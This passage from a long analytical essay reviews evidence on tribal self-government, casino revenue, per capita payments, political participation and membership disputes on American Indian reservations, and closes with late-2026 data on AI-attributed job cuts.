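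The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and invited tribes to adopt written constitutions. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency responsible for reservations, helped draft many of these constitutions and kept most of the power over money and land. Tribal councils could do little more than advise and complain. Congress changed course again in 1953, when it resolved to end federal recognition of some tribes. That year it also passed Public Law 280, which put reservations in several states under state courts.

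The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 lets a tribe take over a federal service, such as a clinic or a forestry office, and receive the federal money to run it. Later laws allowed broader agreements, called compacts, which leave more decisions to the tribe. Like US states, tribes now make laws, run courts and collect taxes, but they have little authority over non-Indians on their land, and Congress can still limit their powers.

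The law on casinos grew out of a dispute over those powers. In the 1980s several states tried to regulate or close the small bingo halls and card rooms that tribes were running. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a state which permits gambling cannot regulate it on tribal land, and Congress responded a year later with the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. Under the Act, a tribe can offer bingo wherever the state permits it, but needs a signed agreement with the state to install slot machines or blackjack tables. The tribe must own the business. It may spend the profits on its government, its members' welfare, economic development, charity and local public services, and it can pay members directly if the federal government approves its plan.

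Tribal casinos took in more than $40 billion in 2023. The federal programmes reserved for tribal economic development provided about $970 million over the five years to 2021, more than half of it in loan guarantees.

### The Harvard Project's thesis

In 1987 the sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt founded the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development to find out why some tribes were escaping poverty and others were not. Cornell and Kalt (1998) argue in *Sovereignty and Nation-Building* that neither natural resources nor outside money is the key to development. The Crow of Montana have timber, rich farmland and some of the world's largest coal reserves, and have received large federal grants and legal settlements. Yet their official unemployment rate was almost 60%. The Mississippi Choctaw had few natural resources, but their factories and other enterprises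 drew several thousand non-Indian workers onto the reservation every day.

Cornell and Kalt argue that a tribe develops when it holds real decision-making power and backs it with capable institutions that suit its culture. They use "capable institutions" to mean stable rules, courts that politicians cannot overrule, a competent civil service, and tribal businesses that managers run without council interference.

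A tribal member who wants to open a shop on land leased from the tribe risks having the council cancel her lease. If the council also hears appeals from the tribal court, the people she is complaining about would decide her case. She may open the shop somewhere else, and the jobs would go with her. A teacher deciding whether to return to the reservation faces a similar risk if councillors give school jobs to their supporters. Cornell and Kalt therefore advise a tribe to build a trustworthy court before it seeks investors.

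Their best-known comparison is between the White Mountain Apache of Arizona and the Oglala Sioux, a Lakota people on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota. The two tribes adopted nearly identical constitutions under the 1934 Act. The table compares the government those constitutions set up with how each people governed itself around 1850.

| | Government under the 1934 Act | Western Apache, about 1850 | Lakota, about 1850 |
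|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Strong, directly elected executive | Strong chief, who chose the council | Council, which chose four executives |
| Disputes | No independent court | The chief decided | Warrior societies enforced the law, even against leaders |
| Economic affairs | Politicians oversaw tribal businesses | The chief oversaw them | The council set the aims, and skilled hunters ran the hunt |

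The new constitution happened to resemble the Apaches' old government, according to Cornell and Kalt's *Where Does Economic Development Really Come From?* (1995). Apaches accepted it as legitimate, and the tribe built lasting businesses in timber, skiing and elk hunting. But the constitution imposed on the Lakota a concentration of power that their own system had carefully prevented. Few people trusted the government at Pine Ridge enough to invest where it had influence, and one tribal business after another failed. More than half of the people in Oglala Lakota County, which lies entirely within the reservation, live below the poverty line, according to *Institutions and Economic Development* (2025).

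The example compares only two tribes, and Cornell and Kalt knew how each had fared before they explained why. The Apaches also have a large pine forest and ski country. Cornell and Kalt accept that resources are part of the difference but say resources can't explain why tribal businesses at Pine Ridge fail. That conclusion seems hasty, because a business far from customers and short of materials is more likely to fail under any government. The Apache case also fits only part of the thesis, because the Apaches had no independent court and their politicians oversaw the tribe's businesses. By two of Cornell and Kalt's own standards, the tribe should have struggled.

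### Courts, forests and clinics

The Harvard Project's other evidence covers more tribes. Among 67 tribes with comparable data, those with strong and independent courts had unemployment about 5% lower, after allowing for other influences on employment. In a survey of about 125 tribal businesses on more than 30 reservations, those with a board to shield managers from politicians were four times as likely to make a profit. Cause and effect may be partly reversed in both results, because a tribe with plenty of jobs can afford a good court, and a council has less reason to interfere in a profitable business.

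The same doubt applies to a newer index that scores reservations from 0 to 13 on property rights, regulation and governance. Across 120 reservations, each extra point is associated with about $1,800 more in median household income, according to Marginal Revolution's *Why Some US Indian Reservations Prosper While Others Struggle* (2026). The article says ten points are worth nearly $18,000, but a correlation cannot show how much a poor tribe would gain by changing its rules.

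Forestry allows a closer comparison, because federal and tribal foresters do the same job under the same harvest limits. The economists Krepps and Caves studied 75 tribes that had taken over forestry from the Bureau of Indian Affairs to differing degrees. For each skilled job that moved from the Bureau to the tribe, output rose by 38,000 board feet of timber and the price the tribe received rose by 4.5%, as Cornell and Kalt (2010) report in *American Indian Self-Determination*. Krepps and Caves controlled for log quality, and harvests stayed within sustainable limits, so the tribes were not simply cutting the best trees faster. Tribal foresters may do better because they answer to the people who own the forest. The tribes that took over more jobs may also have already had better foresters or more valuable timber.

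The evidence on public services is weaker. In a 1998 survey by the National Indian Health Board, respondents from 86% of the health programmes that tribes ran under compacts said waiting times had improved since the tribes took over, and none said they had worsened, but the tribes were rating a change they had chosen.

### Constitutions and merged communities

Tribes partly chose their constitutions, so a prosperous tribe's form of government may result from its prosperity. Akee, Jorgensen and Sunde (2015) looked for an outside influence on the choice in *Critical junctures and economic development*. They studied 70 tribes with written constitutions and at least 750 members, 53 of which had adopted their first constitution under a Democratic US president and 17 under a Republican. Federal officials influenced the drafting, and the tribes that adopted under Democrats more often chose a parliamentary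 system, in which the council picks the chief executive from among its members.

If the president's party affected a tribe's later income only through its constitution, then

effect of a parliamentary system = gap in income between the two groups ÷ gap in the share with a parliamentary system

As a hypothetical example, if the Democratic-era tribes had incomes 10% higher and were 50 percentage points more likely to have parliamentary systems, the estimated effect of a parliamentary system on income would be 20%. The researchers used a fuller version of this method that adjusted for conditions on each reservation in 1900. They found that parliamentary systems significantly raised income per head and the share of adults in the labour force between 1990 and 2009.

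The result depends heavily on that assumption. Many of the Democratic-era constitutions date from the years after 1934, when the federal government was also offering tribes loans and help to buy land, which could have raised incomes under any constitution. An earlier draft, Akee, Jorgensen and Sunde's *Constitutions and Economic Development* (2012), finds no economic difference in a simple comparison of tribes with and without parliamentary systems. The contrast between Democratic-era and Republican-era constitutions also rests on only 17 Republican-era tribes.

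The 2015 study also found little lasting effect from independent courts, which the Harvard Project considers essential. The two findings may be compatible, because Akee's team recorded what each tribe's first constitution said, while Cornell and Kalt judged how independent the courts were in practice. A tribe's constitution can provide for independent courts even if the council removes judges who displease it.

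The strongest test of whether institutions must fit the community comes from the nineteenth century, when the government created reservations and sometimes forced several bands of the same tribe, each used to governing itself, to share one reservation and one government. Dippel (2014) found in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* that these reservations are 30% poorer today than reservations without merged bands. The gap remains when he compares reservations of the same tribe, so differences in language or tradition between tribes cannot explain it.

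Officials might still have merged the bands that were already weakest. Dippel therefore used mining rushes, which led the government to crowd bands together because miners wanted their land, regardless of what the bands were like. This approach also pointed to a large economic loss. He argues that old divisions led to political conflict and worse local government, which held back the economy. His work supports Cornell and Kalt's view that a government must seem legitimate to the people under it, and it implies that handing power to a divided community may do little good.

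*Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations* (Frye and Parker, 2021) tested the value of autonomy more directly. Tribes had voted on whether to accept the 1934 Act, which brought continuing federal oversight and constitutions that needed federal approval. The tribes that stayed outside the Act had more autonomy, and income per head on their reservations was 12–15% higher in 2016, even among reservations with similar incomes in the 1930s. But incomes also varied more widely among the autonomous reservations, and more of them did badly. Federal oversight seems to have limited both the damage from poor decisions and the rewards from good ones. The tribes that rejected the Act may also have been more united or better led to begin with, which could explain some of the difference in income.

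According to *The Durability and Dynamism of American Indian Constitutional Reform*, scholars now generally accept that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had no single model constitution for all tribes, though several did receive a model document. The common account that Washington imposed the same constitution on nearly every tribe is therefore too simple. Comparisons between tribes inside and outside the Indian Reorganization Act group together tribes with quite different constitutions.

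### Youth suicide in British Columbia

Local control might affect more than income. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide between 1987 and 1992 in nearly 200 First Nations (the Canadian term for many of the country's Indigenous peoples) communities in British Columbia. They counted six signs of local control: a degree of self-government, efforts to secure title to traditional lands, and community control of schools, health services, police and fire services, and cultural facilities.

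About 138 young people per 100,000 died by suicide each year in communities with none of the six signs, while no young people did in communities with all six. The rate generally fell as the number of signs rose, and a later round of data showed a similar pattern.

The figure of zero needs careful interpretation because many of these communities are tiny. Even at the highest rate in the study, a village with 100 young people would expect about 0.7 suicides in five years and have an even chance of recording none. The overall pattern is more convincing because it pools many communities. Even so, a community in crisis may be less able to negotiate for control of its schools, so the lack of control could be a result of its troubles as well as a cause. Chandler and Lalonde showed that suicide rates vary greatly among First Nations and that local control is a good predictor of where they are low.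 They could not show that transferring control would by itself prevent deaths.

### State courts, selection and location

The economists Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2008. They compared reservations that Public Law 280 had placed under state courts with those that kept their own courts, and found that incomes had grown faster under the state courts. They argue that lenders and business partners from outside the reservation are readier to invest under state courts because they are more familiar with them. These outsiders may not know how a tribal court will treat a contract, and may fear that it will favour the tribe. Parker and another economist later found that tribes did better with less federal oversight.

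Akee, Jones and Simeonova object that Anderson and Parker did not account for how tribes came under the law. Congress first applied it to whole states, including California, Minnesota and Oregon, and tribes there may have prospered because the surrounding economy did. A 2014 study by Valentina Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues found that reservations under the law had more crime and lower family incomes. The states received no extra money to police the reservations, tribal courts lost funding, and state and tribal police were sometimes unsure which cases they should handle.

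Anderson and Parker's finding conflicts less with the Harvard Project's view than it first appears, because both sides think that people invest where they expect courts to be fair. They disagree about whose courts can earn that trust. Tribal courts evidently can. The courts of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation in Oklahoma have such a good reputation that a neighbouring non-Indian township chose to use them for its municipal cases. But a tribe with a weak court may lose investment for years before it builds a better one.

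A broader objection is that already successful tribes may be the ones able to take control, because running a hospital or forest takes trained staff and a stable council. Many of the Harvard Project's success stories come from its awards for good tribal government, so they don't show how often the same approach fails elsewhere. The Project also advises tribes and trains their leaders, so its researchers have a stake in the conclusion.

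This objection is strongest against the comparisons of courts and businesses, and weakest against Dippel's, because the government merged the bands without their consent. The Wabanaki tribes of Maine also help to answer it. A 1980 land settlement left them with fewer powers than other tribes, so their limited control does not simply reflect limited ability. Research by Kalt and others suggests that they have made considerably less economic progress than tribes elsewhere, though there are only a few of them and rural Maine is poor.

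Resources and history matter too. Tribes that relied on the bison before its near-extinction still have incomes about 25% lower than other tribes, and differences in self-government do not explain the gap. Location matters even more for casinos, although good government helps a tribe run one well. In 2004 the 15 largest of 367 tribal gaming sites earned more than 37% of the revenue, and most of the big earners were near large cities.

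### Did casinos help through cash, jobs or tribal budgets?

During the 1990s, real income per head among American Indians on reservations rose by 36% in tribes with gaming and 30% in tribes without it, compared with 11% for the United States as a whole. Cornell and Kalt take this as evidence that self-government, rather than gambling, drove most of the growth. Tribal incomes could grow without a casino, but they started from a very low base. In Akee, Jorgensen and Sunde's sample, income per head rose by about $1,460 over the decade, in 1990 dollars. An 11% rise on the national average of about $19,400 is more than $2,100, so the gap in dollars grew even though tribal incomes rose faster in percentage terms.

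In *Assessing the Impact of Indian Gaming on American Indian Nations*, Conner and Taggart compared 330 tribes in the 1990 and 2000 censuses to see which gained most from gaming. Among tribes in states that permitted full tribal casinos, they separated the 41 that had approved plans to make per capita payments from the 120 that did not. They adjusted for each tribe's position in 1990, its population, how urban it was and how many of its residents were not Indian. The table shows how each group differed in 2000 from tribes without gaming.

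| | Casino, no payments | Casino and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, Indian residents | +$830 | +$3,940 |
| Median household income, all residents | +$1,830 | +$4,890 |
| Unemployment rate, Indian residents | +0.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Share of Indian adults in the labour force | −1.0 points | −7.2 points |
| Share of all residents on public assistance | −2.4 points | −7.5 points |

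All the differences for tribes with payments are statistically significant. For tribes without payments, only the fall in public assistance is clear, and the income gains are borderline. Bingo alone made no detectable difference.

Unemployment fell, but the share of Indian adults with jobs appears to have fallen too. The unemployment rate counts only people who are working or looking for work, so it drops when jobseekers give up. At the average rates for all the tribes, about 46% of Indian adults had jobs. Applying the changes for tribes with payments lowers that to about 41%. This drop of roughly 5 points is similar to the 4.1-point drop that Vivalt and her colleagues found in OpenResearch's trial.

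The payments may not have caused these changes in income and work. Conner and Taggart knew which tribes made payments but not how much they paid. A tribe with a very profitable casino is more likely to share the profits, and half of the tribes with payments had fewer than 190 residents. Part of their income gain is the payment itself. In large, wealthy states with no commercial casinos, where conditions were best, the income gain reached almost $6,900 per person, and labour force participation fell by more than 11 percentage points.

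Payments also change who lives on a reservation. Emilia Simeonova and her colleagues linked tax and census records to follow the same people, and found that both casinos and payments drew working-age members back. Unmarried parents responded most to casinos, and married couples without children responded most to payments. If those couples were less likely to work, the reservation's labor force participation rate would fall even if no one changed their work habits.

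Following individuals is a better way to separate the effect of the payments from the effect of the casino. In another study, Simeonova's team ranked taxpayers by income and found that a casino moved people living on the reservation up about one percentile, whatever their race. American Indians on reservations that also made payments rose almost two percentiles more. This suggests that the payments raised members' incomes more than the casino did through jobs and trade. Because the payments count as income, that result is expected and does not show that the tribe's economy became more productive.

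Casino openings were followed by modest job gains for American Indians. Akee, Jones and Simeonova used tax records from 2005 to 2017 to compare zip codes where a tribal casino opened after 2005 with other reservation zip codes in the same states. Two to four years after an opening, a zip code had 5 to 10 more American Indians working in gambling, hotels and restaurants, a rise of about 2% to 4%. Their yearly pay there rose by about $2,000, or 16%, which suggests better wages, more hours or less turnover. The estimated rise in jobs for workers of all races was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, and other industries did not change.

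Many casino jobs also go to outsiders. A survey of most of Washington state's tribes found that 81% of their gaming employees were not Indian. Hiring outsiders still benefits the region, and the tribe keeps the profits, but it limits how much a casino helps members who need work.

*Place-Based Economic Development and Long-Run Firm Employment and Sales* (Aguilar, Akee and Mykerezi, 2024) followed individual firms over several decades and found larger gains. Jobs and sales rose substantially after a casino opened. Existing firms grew over the next two to five years, including some in industries unrelated to gambling or tourism. The two studies' results may differ because many of the most profitable casinos opened in the 1990s, too early for the tax data to capture. Casinos that open later, near existing rivals, probably create fewer jobs.

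Researchers know least about tribal budgets, even though the law directs casino profits mainly towards public purposes. A national comparison would require figures on what each tribe spent, which tribes seldom publish. Cornell and Kalt describe tribes rebuilding roads, water systems and clinics that federal agencies had neglected. In the late 1970s the Citizen Potawatomi had two and a half acres of trust land and $550 in the bank. The tribe now owns a bank, shops, a farm and a casino, and it spends its income on health care, education and loans to members' businesses instead of per capita payments. The Eastern Band children's early gains came before most of the new services, which suggests that cash can help on its own, though how payments affect a tribe's budget decisions is a separate question.

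### Can one say "drives"?

The 1975 Act applied to every recognised tribe at once, so no similar group stayed under federal control for comparison, and nobody can say with much precision what its national effect was. The Crow gained the same legal powers as the Choctaw, but the tribes differed in how they used them and what else they had to work with. "Drives" is therefore too strong if it means that transferring power will normally lead to growth. It is more accurate to say that self-government makes development possible and raises incomes on average, but that its results depend on the quality and legitimacy of the tribe's institutions. Tribes can own casinos, for example, only because the law treats tribes as governments, but casino profits also depend a good deal on location and limits on competition.

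Around 2010, income per head on reservations was less than half the US average. If a reservation at 45% of the average gained the 15% that Frye and Parker associate with autonomy, it would reach about 52%. If it instead recovered the whole loss Dippel attributes to merged bands, it would reach about 64%. Either would be a large improvement, but residents would still be much poorer than other Americans.

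## Do cash payments strengthen or weaken self-government?

A government answers to its citizens only if they take some part in politics. Regular cash payments might make that easier by giving people more time and energy. If the payments are a share of public profits, recipients have a reason to watch how their leaders earn and spend those profits. But they might also stop caring about much besides the payment.

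### Voting in the Cherokee study

Richer Americans are more likely to vote than poorer ones. Many political scientists explain the gap with the resource model, in which voting takes time, knowledge and energy, and money makes these easier to get. If the model is right, giving people money should raise turnout, especially among the poor.

In *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020) tested this on the families in the Great Smoky Mountains Study. They matched parents and children to official voter records by name, date of birth and sometimes address, and counted anyone they could not find as a non-voter. About 45% of the parents and 47% of the children, who were adults by then, had registered to vote.

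The casino payments did not change how often parents voted. Turnout was 22% among American Indian parents and 49% among their non-Indian neighbours, and the payments did not narrow the gap. The study's online appendix rules out an average increase of more than about 2.5 percentage points, and poorer parents responded no more than better-off ones.

The researchers again compared children in the two younger cohorts with those in the oldest, in both American Indian and non-Indian families. They also split the families at the median income before the casino opened, about $27,000.

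| | Below-median income | Above-median income |
|---|---|---|
| Children who voted at least once, 2002–2014 | 24.1% | 41.0% |
| Effect on voting at least once, youngest cohort | +28.9 points | −11.5 points |
| Effect on voting at least once, middle cohort | +23.1 points | −3.8 points |
| Effect on share of elections voted in, youngest cohort | +12.8 points | −2.3 points |

The gains among children from poorer homes are statistically significant, while the falls among the others could easily be due to chance. For all the children together, the estimated gain in voting at least once was 7 or 8 points, which could also be due to chance. The finding therefore depends on splitting the sample by income. The researchers had a good reason to do that, since theory predicts that extra money matters most to people who have little, but it leaves only a few dozen American Indian children in each group.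 The margin of error for the youngest cohort runs from about 13 points to 45. An effect larger than the group's average rate of voting is hard to take at face value, and the estimate has changed between versions. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) puts the gain at 8 to 20 points across the measures of voting, while the later appendix gives 12 to 29.

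The researchers doubt that the children were copying their parents, whose voting had not changed. In Brookings' *How do we get more young people to vote as adults*, they suggest that children in families with more money moved house less, formed stronger ties to the people around them and stayed in school longer. If longer schooling explains the effect, the extra family income may not be the only cause, because the tribe also let young members collect their own payments sooner if they graduated.

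These results cover only state and federal elections. The tribe holds its own elections in different years and months, and the voter records do not include them. The study therefore does not show whether the payments led members to take part in the tribal government that sends the money.

### A trial that left politics almost unchanged

OpenResearch's trial is a cleaner test for adults. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman et al., 2024) found that $1,000 a month had no effect on political participation or engagement. The trial rules out the rise in turnout that would be expected if income fully explained why richer people vote more, but a smaller rise remains possible.

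Recipients' opinions barely changed either. Americans with higher incomes tend to be more conservative on economic questions, but recipients did not become more conservative on them. Their trust in government, support for democracy and hostility to the other party stayed about the same. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, and even as something the government should require before it helps people, although they were working less themselves.

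Recipients felt slightly warmer toward their own racial group and other groups, rating them about 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than the control group did. They also thought better of their governor, particularly in Illinois, though no governor was involved in the payments. The researchers think people in a better mood give some of the credit to whoever they are asked about.

The team also interviewed some participants five times. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that almost every recipient said the money had not changed their involvement in politics. One woman began going to political events during the trial, but she credited a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic. Those who avoided politics mostly found it too angry or had lost faith in it. Some said they lacked the energy to follow it, as the resource model predicts, and $1,000 a month evidently did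 not change that.

### Childhood, bureaucracy and the source of the money

Cash payments did not increase voting among adults in either the Cherokee or the OpenResearch study, although Cherokee parents received payments that looked permanent and OpenResearch's participants received larger ones for three years. The studies differ only in what they show about people who were children when the money arrived, and OpenResearch has not yet followed any of them into adulthood. Interest in politics tends to settle by about 18, so money that reaches a family before then might influence a habit that later money cannot.

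Swedish lottery data don't support this idea. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) found that parents' winnings had no significant effect on whether their children took part in politics. The winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. The Swedish result makes the Cherokee finding less likely to be right, but doesn't refute it, because more than 80% of Swedes vote in national elections and there was less room for winnings to raise turnout.

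It might also matter that the whole tribe received the money and that the tribe's own government paid it. But the parents got the same payments from the same government and their voting in state and federal elections did not change, which is evidence against this.

The strongest evidence that cash can raise turnout among adults comes from Finland's trial, where the money replaced benefits of about the same size. In *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen linked the recipients and more than 170,000 other unemployed people to official turnout records. In the 2017 municipal elections, turnout was about 36% in the comparison group and about 3 points higher among recipients. With 2,000 recipients, chance could produce a difference of roughly 2 points. The gain persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

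The increase in turnout came mostly from people who vote in some elections but not others, whose turnout rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Turnout did not change among people who nearly always or almost never vote. Only recipients who found a job became richer, since they kept the payment, and their turnout did not rise. The increase seems to have come from those who stayed unemployed. Hirvonen and his co-authors think that freedom from the employment office's demands raised people's trust in politics and their belief that they could influence it. They are cautious about comparing the two groups, since people who find jobs differ from people who don't.

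Another explanation is that the recipients knew they were part of a famous national experiment and the comparison group did not. Being chosen may have made them more interested in politics for a while, though the effect on later elections suggests a more lasting change. If the Finnish researchers are right, a government could strengthen civic agency without spending much more by attaching fewer conditions to the benefits it already pays.

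### Casinos in the pandemic

Payments might also change what governments do. In 2020 tribal governments had to decide for themselves whether to close their casinos, because state orders did not bind them. Closing a casino protected staff and members from COVID-19, which was killing American Indians at a higher age-adjusted rate than other Americans, but it also cut off the tribe's main income. *Effects of Per-capita Payments on Tribal Governance*, an early draft of the main study of these decisions, describes how members of the Sycuan Band in California pressed their leaders to reopen a casino that supplied about 80% of the government's revenue.

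In *Effects of per capita payments on governance*, Crepelle, Mahdavi and Parker (2022) expected tribes that share profits with members to reopen their casinos sooner. They start from the median voter, the person whose views are in the middle of the electorate. When voters choose along a single scale, such as how long to close a casino, the position nearest the median voter's can beat any other in a majority vote, so elected leaders have reason to adopt it.

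Suppose a tribe closes its casino during a virus outbreak. If it spends all its casino profits on a recreation centre, a park and language classes, the closure threatens these services, but the median voter can do without some of them for a few months and was probably avoiding the recreation centre anyway because of the virus. If the tribe instead pays the profits out to its members, the closure takes away money that the voter uses for food and rent, and people on reservations often find it hard to borrow. She will want the casino to reopen sooner, even if she is just as afraid of the virus.

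To test this, Crepelle's team recorded how many days each of 444 tribal casinos was closed between February 2020 and February 2022. Every casino closed, for between 17 and 472 days. The team combined these records with a database of tribes that had ever made payments from gaming revenue, and had enough data to include 210 to 226 casinos in the main comparisons. Casinos of tribes that had made payments closed for about 91 days on average, compared with about 120 days for those of other tribes.

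The paper reports that casinos with payments stayed open 17–29% longer, after adjusting for casino size, nearby population and, in some versions, the state. This wording overstates the effect, because the 17–29% is the reduction in days closed. Over two years, a drop from 120 days closed to 91 means only about 5% more days open. The paper's results table also implies a slightly smaller reduction in days closed, of 16–27%.

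The pattern across tribes fits the idea that members needed the money. The difference disappeared near cities and in high-income areas, where members could more easily earn a living elsewhere. Tribes with large coal or oil reserves kept their casinos closed roughly 50% longer than others, presumably because they had another source of revenue.

The Ho-Chunk Nation in Wisconsin is a less clear case. Its six casinos supplied more than three quarters of the government's revenue, and when they closed in March 2020 the tribe stopped its per capita payments and cut other programmes. Members blamed the president, who fell out with the legislature. The casinos began to reopen that May, but the one at Tomah stayed closed for more than 470 days, among the longest closures in the country.

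### What the comparison can't settle

Tribes choose whether to pay their members, so the two groups differed before the pandemic. Those that paid had about twice as many gaming machines per casino and about a quarter as many American Indian residents on their reservations. The Navajo, one of the largest tribes, rejected payments decades ago because each person's share would have been small. Adjusting for size and location helps, but a tribe's savings, its debts or its members' views on public health might still affect both decisions.

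Crepelle's team calculated that such a hidden factor, if it were three times as closely related to payments and closures as casino size is, would shrink the estimate by about 40% and leave it statistically significant. This is reassuring about moderate biases, but nobody knows how strong the missing factors are. The pandemic did not cause the payments, because the tribes in the sample had decided whether to make them at least 13 years earlier. But a tribe that preferred cash to public services then may also have preferred to keep businesses open in 2020. In that case, its members' existing priorities could explain both choices.

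The data also record only whether a tribe had ever made payments, so a tribe that paid a few hundred dollars a year counts the same as one that paid over a million. The researchers did not measure infections, so they cannot say whether opening sooner did members more harm than good.

### A stake in government, or dependence on it

Crepelle and colleagues give arguments for and against payments. In favor, they argue that equal shares leave politicians less money to steer to friends and relatives, and that members who live far from the reservation get as much as the chief's relatives. Members also gain a direct interest in how well the tribe runs its businesses, which could make them more active citizens.

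However, money paid to members cannot also fund police, roads or cultural programmes. Once people have planned their spending around the payment, or borrowed against it, a politician who proposes a smaller one risks losing office, even if the tribe badly needs a clinic. A fall in casino profits then reduces the income of every household and the government at the same time.

Payments may also weaken demand for good public services. A member who can afford a private school has less reason to complain about the tribal one. Crepelle's team borrows this argument from research on migrants' families, who use the money sent home to buy services that the state would otherwise provide. If tribal members behave the same way, they may judge their government mainly on whether the payment arrives, and leaders could neglect much of their other work.

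The pandemic result fits both accounts. A council that reopened because members needed the money was doing what voters wanted, which is what self-government means, but it was also under pressure that the payments had helped to create. Choosing between the accounts would require comparing tribes with and without payments on election turnout, spending on services and how often voters remove bad leaders, and there is little evidence on these.

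### Alaska's dividend and the state budget

Alaska Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the state's Permanent Fund dividend, wanted every resident to have a reason to defend the fund against politicians who might spend it. In that respect the dividend worked well. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and the fund has since grown to about $80 billion.

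The same loyalty made the dividend hard to cut when the state ran short of money. Oil prices fell by more than half after 2014, leaving the state, which has no income tax or general sales tax, with a deficit of billions of dollars. When legislators could not agree on how to close it, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and each resident received $1,022.

A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued. They argued that the law required the state to transfer the money automatically, so the governor had no spending decision to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state constitution generally forbids lawmakers from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment creating the fund allowed the state to save oil money in it, but did not exempt the dividend from the yearly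 budget. The dividend must therefore compete for money with schools, prisons and other state spending, and the governor may veto it.

Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full dividend under the old formula. The next year he vetoed more than $400 million of state spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. His opponents began a campaign to recall him, and he later agreed to a smaller cut to the university. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, about half of what the formula would have produced.

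The formula is still in state law, and the argument recurs every year. The $3,900 dividend Dunleavy proposed for 2025 would have cost about $2.4 billion, nearly two thirds of what the state could withdraw from the fund that year. Lawmakers approved about a quarter of what he asked for and kept the basic dividend at that level in 2026.

A dividend cut also affects who pays for public services. It takes the same sum from a fisherman's child as from a surgeon, so it costs the poor a larger share of their income than almost any tax would. An income tax would take more from the surgeon and also apply to people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. Residents can have both a large dividend and good schools only if someone pays more tax, and so far the legislature has found it easier to shrink the dividend.

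This politics is messier than Hammond hoped for, but it is democratic. Voters have punished and rewarded politicians over the dividend, and the larger payments in election years suggest that legislators expect people to notice. Hirvonen and colleagues also cite a study in which Loeffler compared changes in turnout across states and found that the dividend raised voting in Alaska, though the oil boom makes this result less certain, as it does the research on employment.

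### Who counts as a member

Alaska has to pay anyone who settles there and meets its eligibility rules, but a tribe decides who its members are. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Julia Martinez of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico could not challenge her tribe's membership rules in federal court. The rules excluded her children because their father was Navajo, but admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe.

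Per capita payments give existing members a reason to keep the tribe small. If a tribe shares $10 million equally among 1,000 people, each gets $10,000. Removing 100 of them raises everyone else's payment to about $11,100. Removing members hardly improves a road or a language class for those who remain. It does free up shared houses and clinic appointments, so the incentive exists without payments, but cash makes it larger and easier to calculate.

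The best-known cases seem to support this. In the mid-2000s the Pechanga Band in southern California removed more than 200 people from its membership rolls, saying they did not descend from the right ancestors. At the time, each adult member received more than $100,000 a year. The Chukchansi of central California removed hundreds of members, and the tribe split into factions that each claimed to be its government. In October 2014 armed men from one faction entered the casino complex, and a federal judge closed the casino for more than a year.

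These cases show that payments and expulsions can go together, but they are also the cases that attract reporters. The Nooksack Tribe in Washington state fought over removing about 300 people, though its gambling business was small and one of its two casinos closed in 2015. That dispute was about ancestry and control of the council. The Martinez case began long before tribal casinos existed.

Comparing the sizes of tribes also can't show whether payments lead tribes to restrict membership. Tribes that make payments are much smaller, but small tribes have more reason to start paying because each share is larger, as the Navajo decision shows. A convincing test would track membership rules and removals in the same tribes before and after payments began, and in similar tribes that never paid.

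Payments can also increase membership. In 2021 the Navajo Nation gave its members hardship payments from federal pandemic aid, and enrolment rose from about 306,000 to almost 400,000 as previously unregistered people applied. It is plausible that payments encourage some rich, small tribes to shrink, but this is unproven as a general rule.

The damage a dispute does depends partly on who makes the final decision. In Oregon, the Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde, which also shares casino profits, removed dozens of descendants of a nineteenth-century chief from membership. In 2016 the tribe's own court of appeals reversed the decision and restored their membership.

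## What do the studies imply for income policy if AI replaces much paid work?

The Cherokee, Alaska and OpenResearch payments all went to people living in an economy with plenty of jobs. Several heads of AI companies now propose similar payments for an economy that lacks jobs, which was still a forecast in late 2026.

### Jobs in late 2026

*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. But with an ageing workforce and less immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Three forecasts for 2027 put the rate between 4.1% and 4.5%. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that 59.3% of people aged 16 or over had jobs in October, a share that had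 barely changed since January.

Employers blame AI for more layoffs than they used to. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts to AI, up 160%, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). That is about one job for every 1,150 employed people. The count depends on the reasons employers choose to give, and some may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

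AI also creates work, at least for now. The bank Goldman Sachs compares 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Many of those construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

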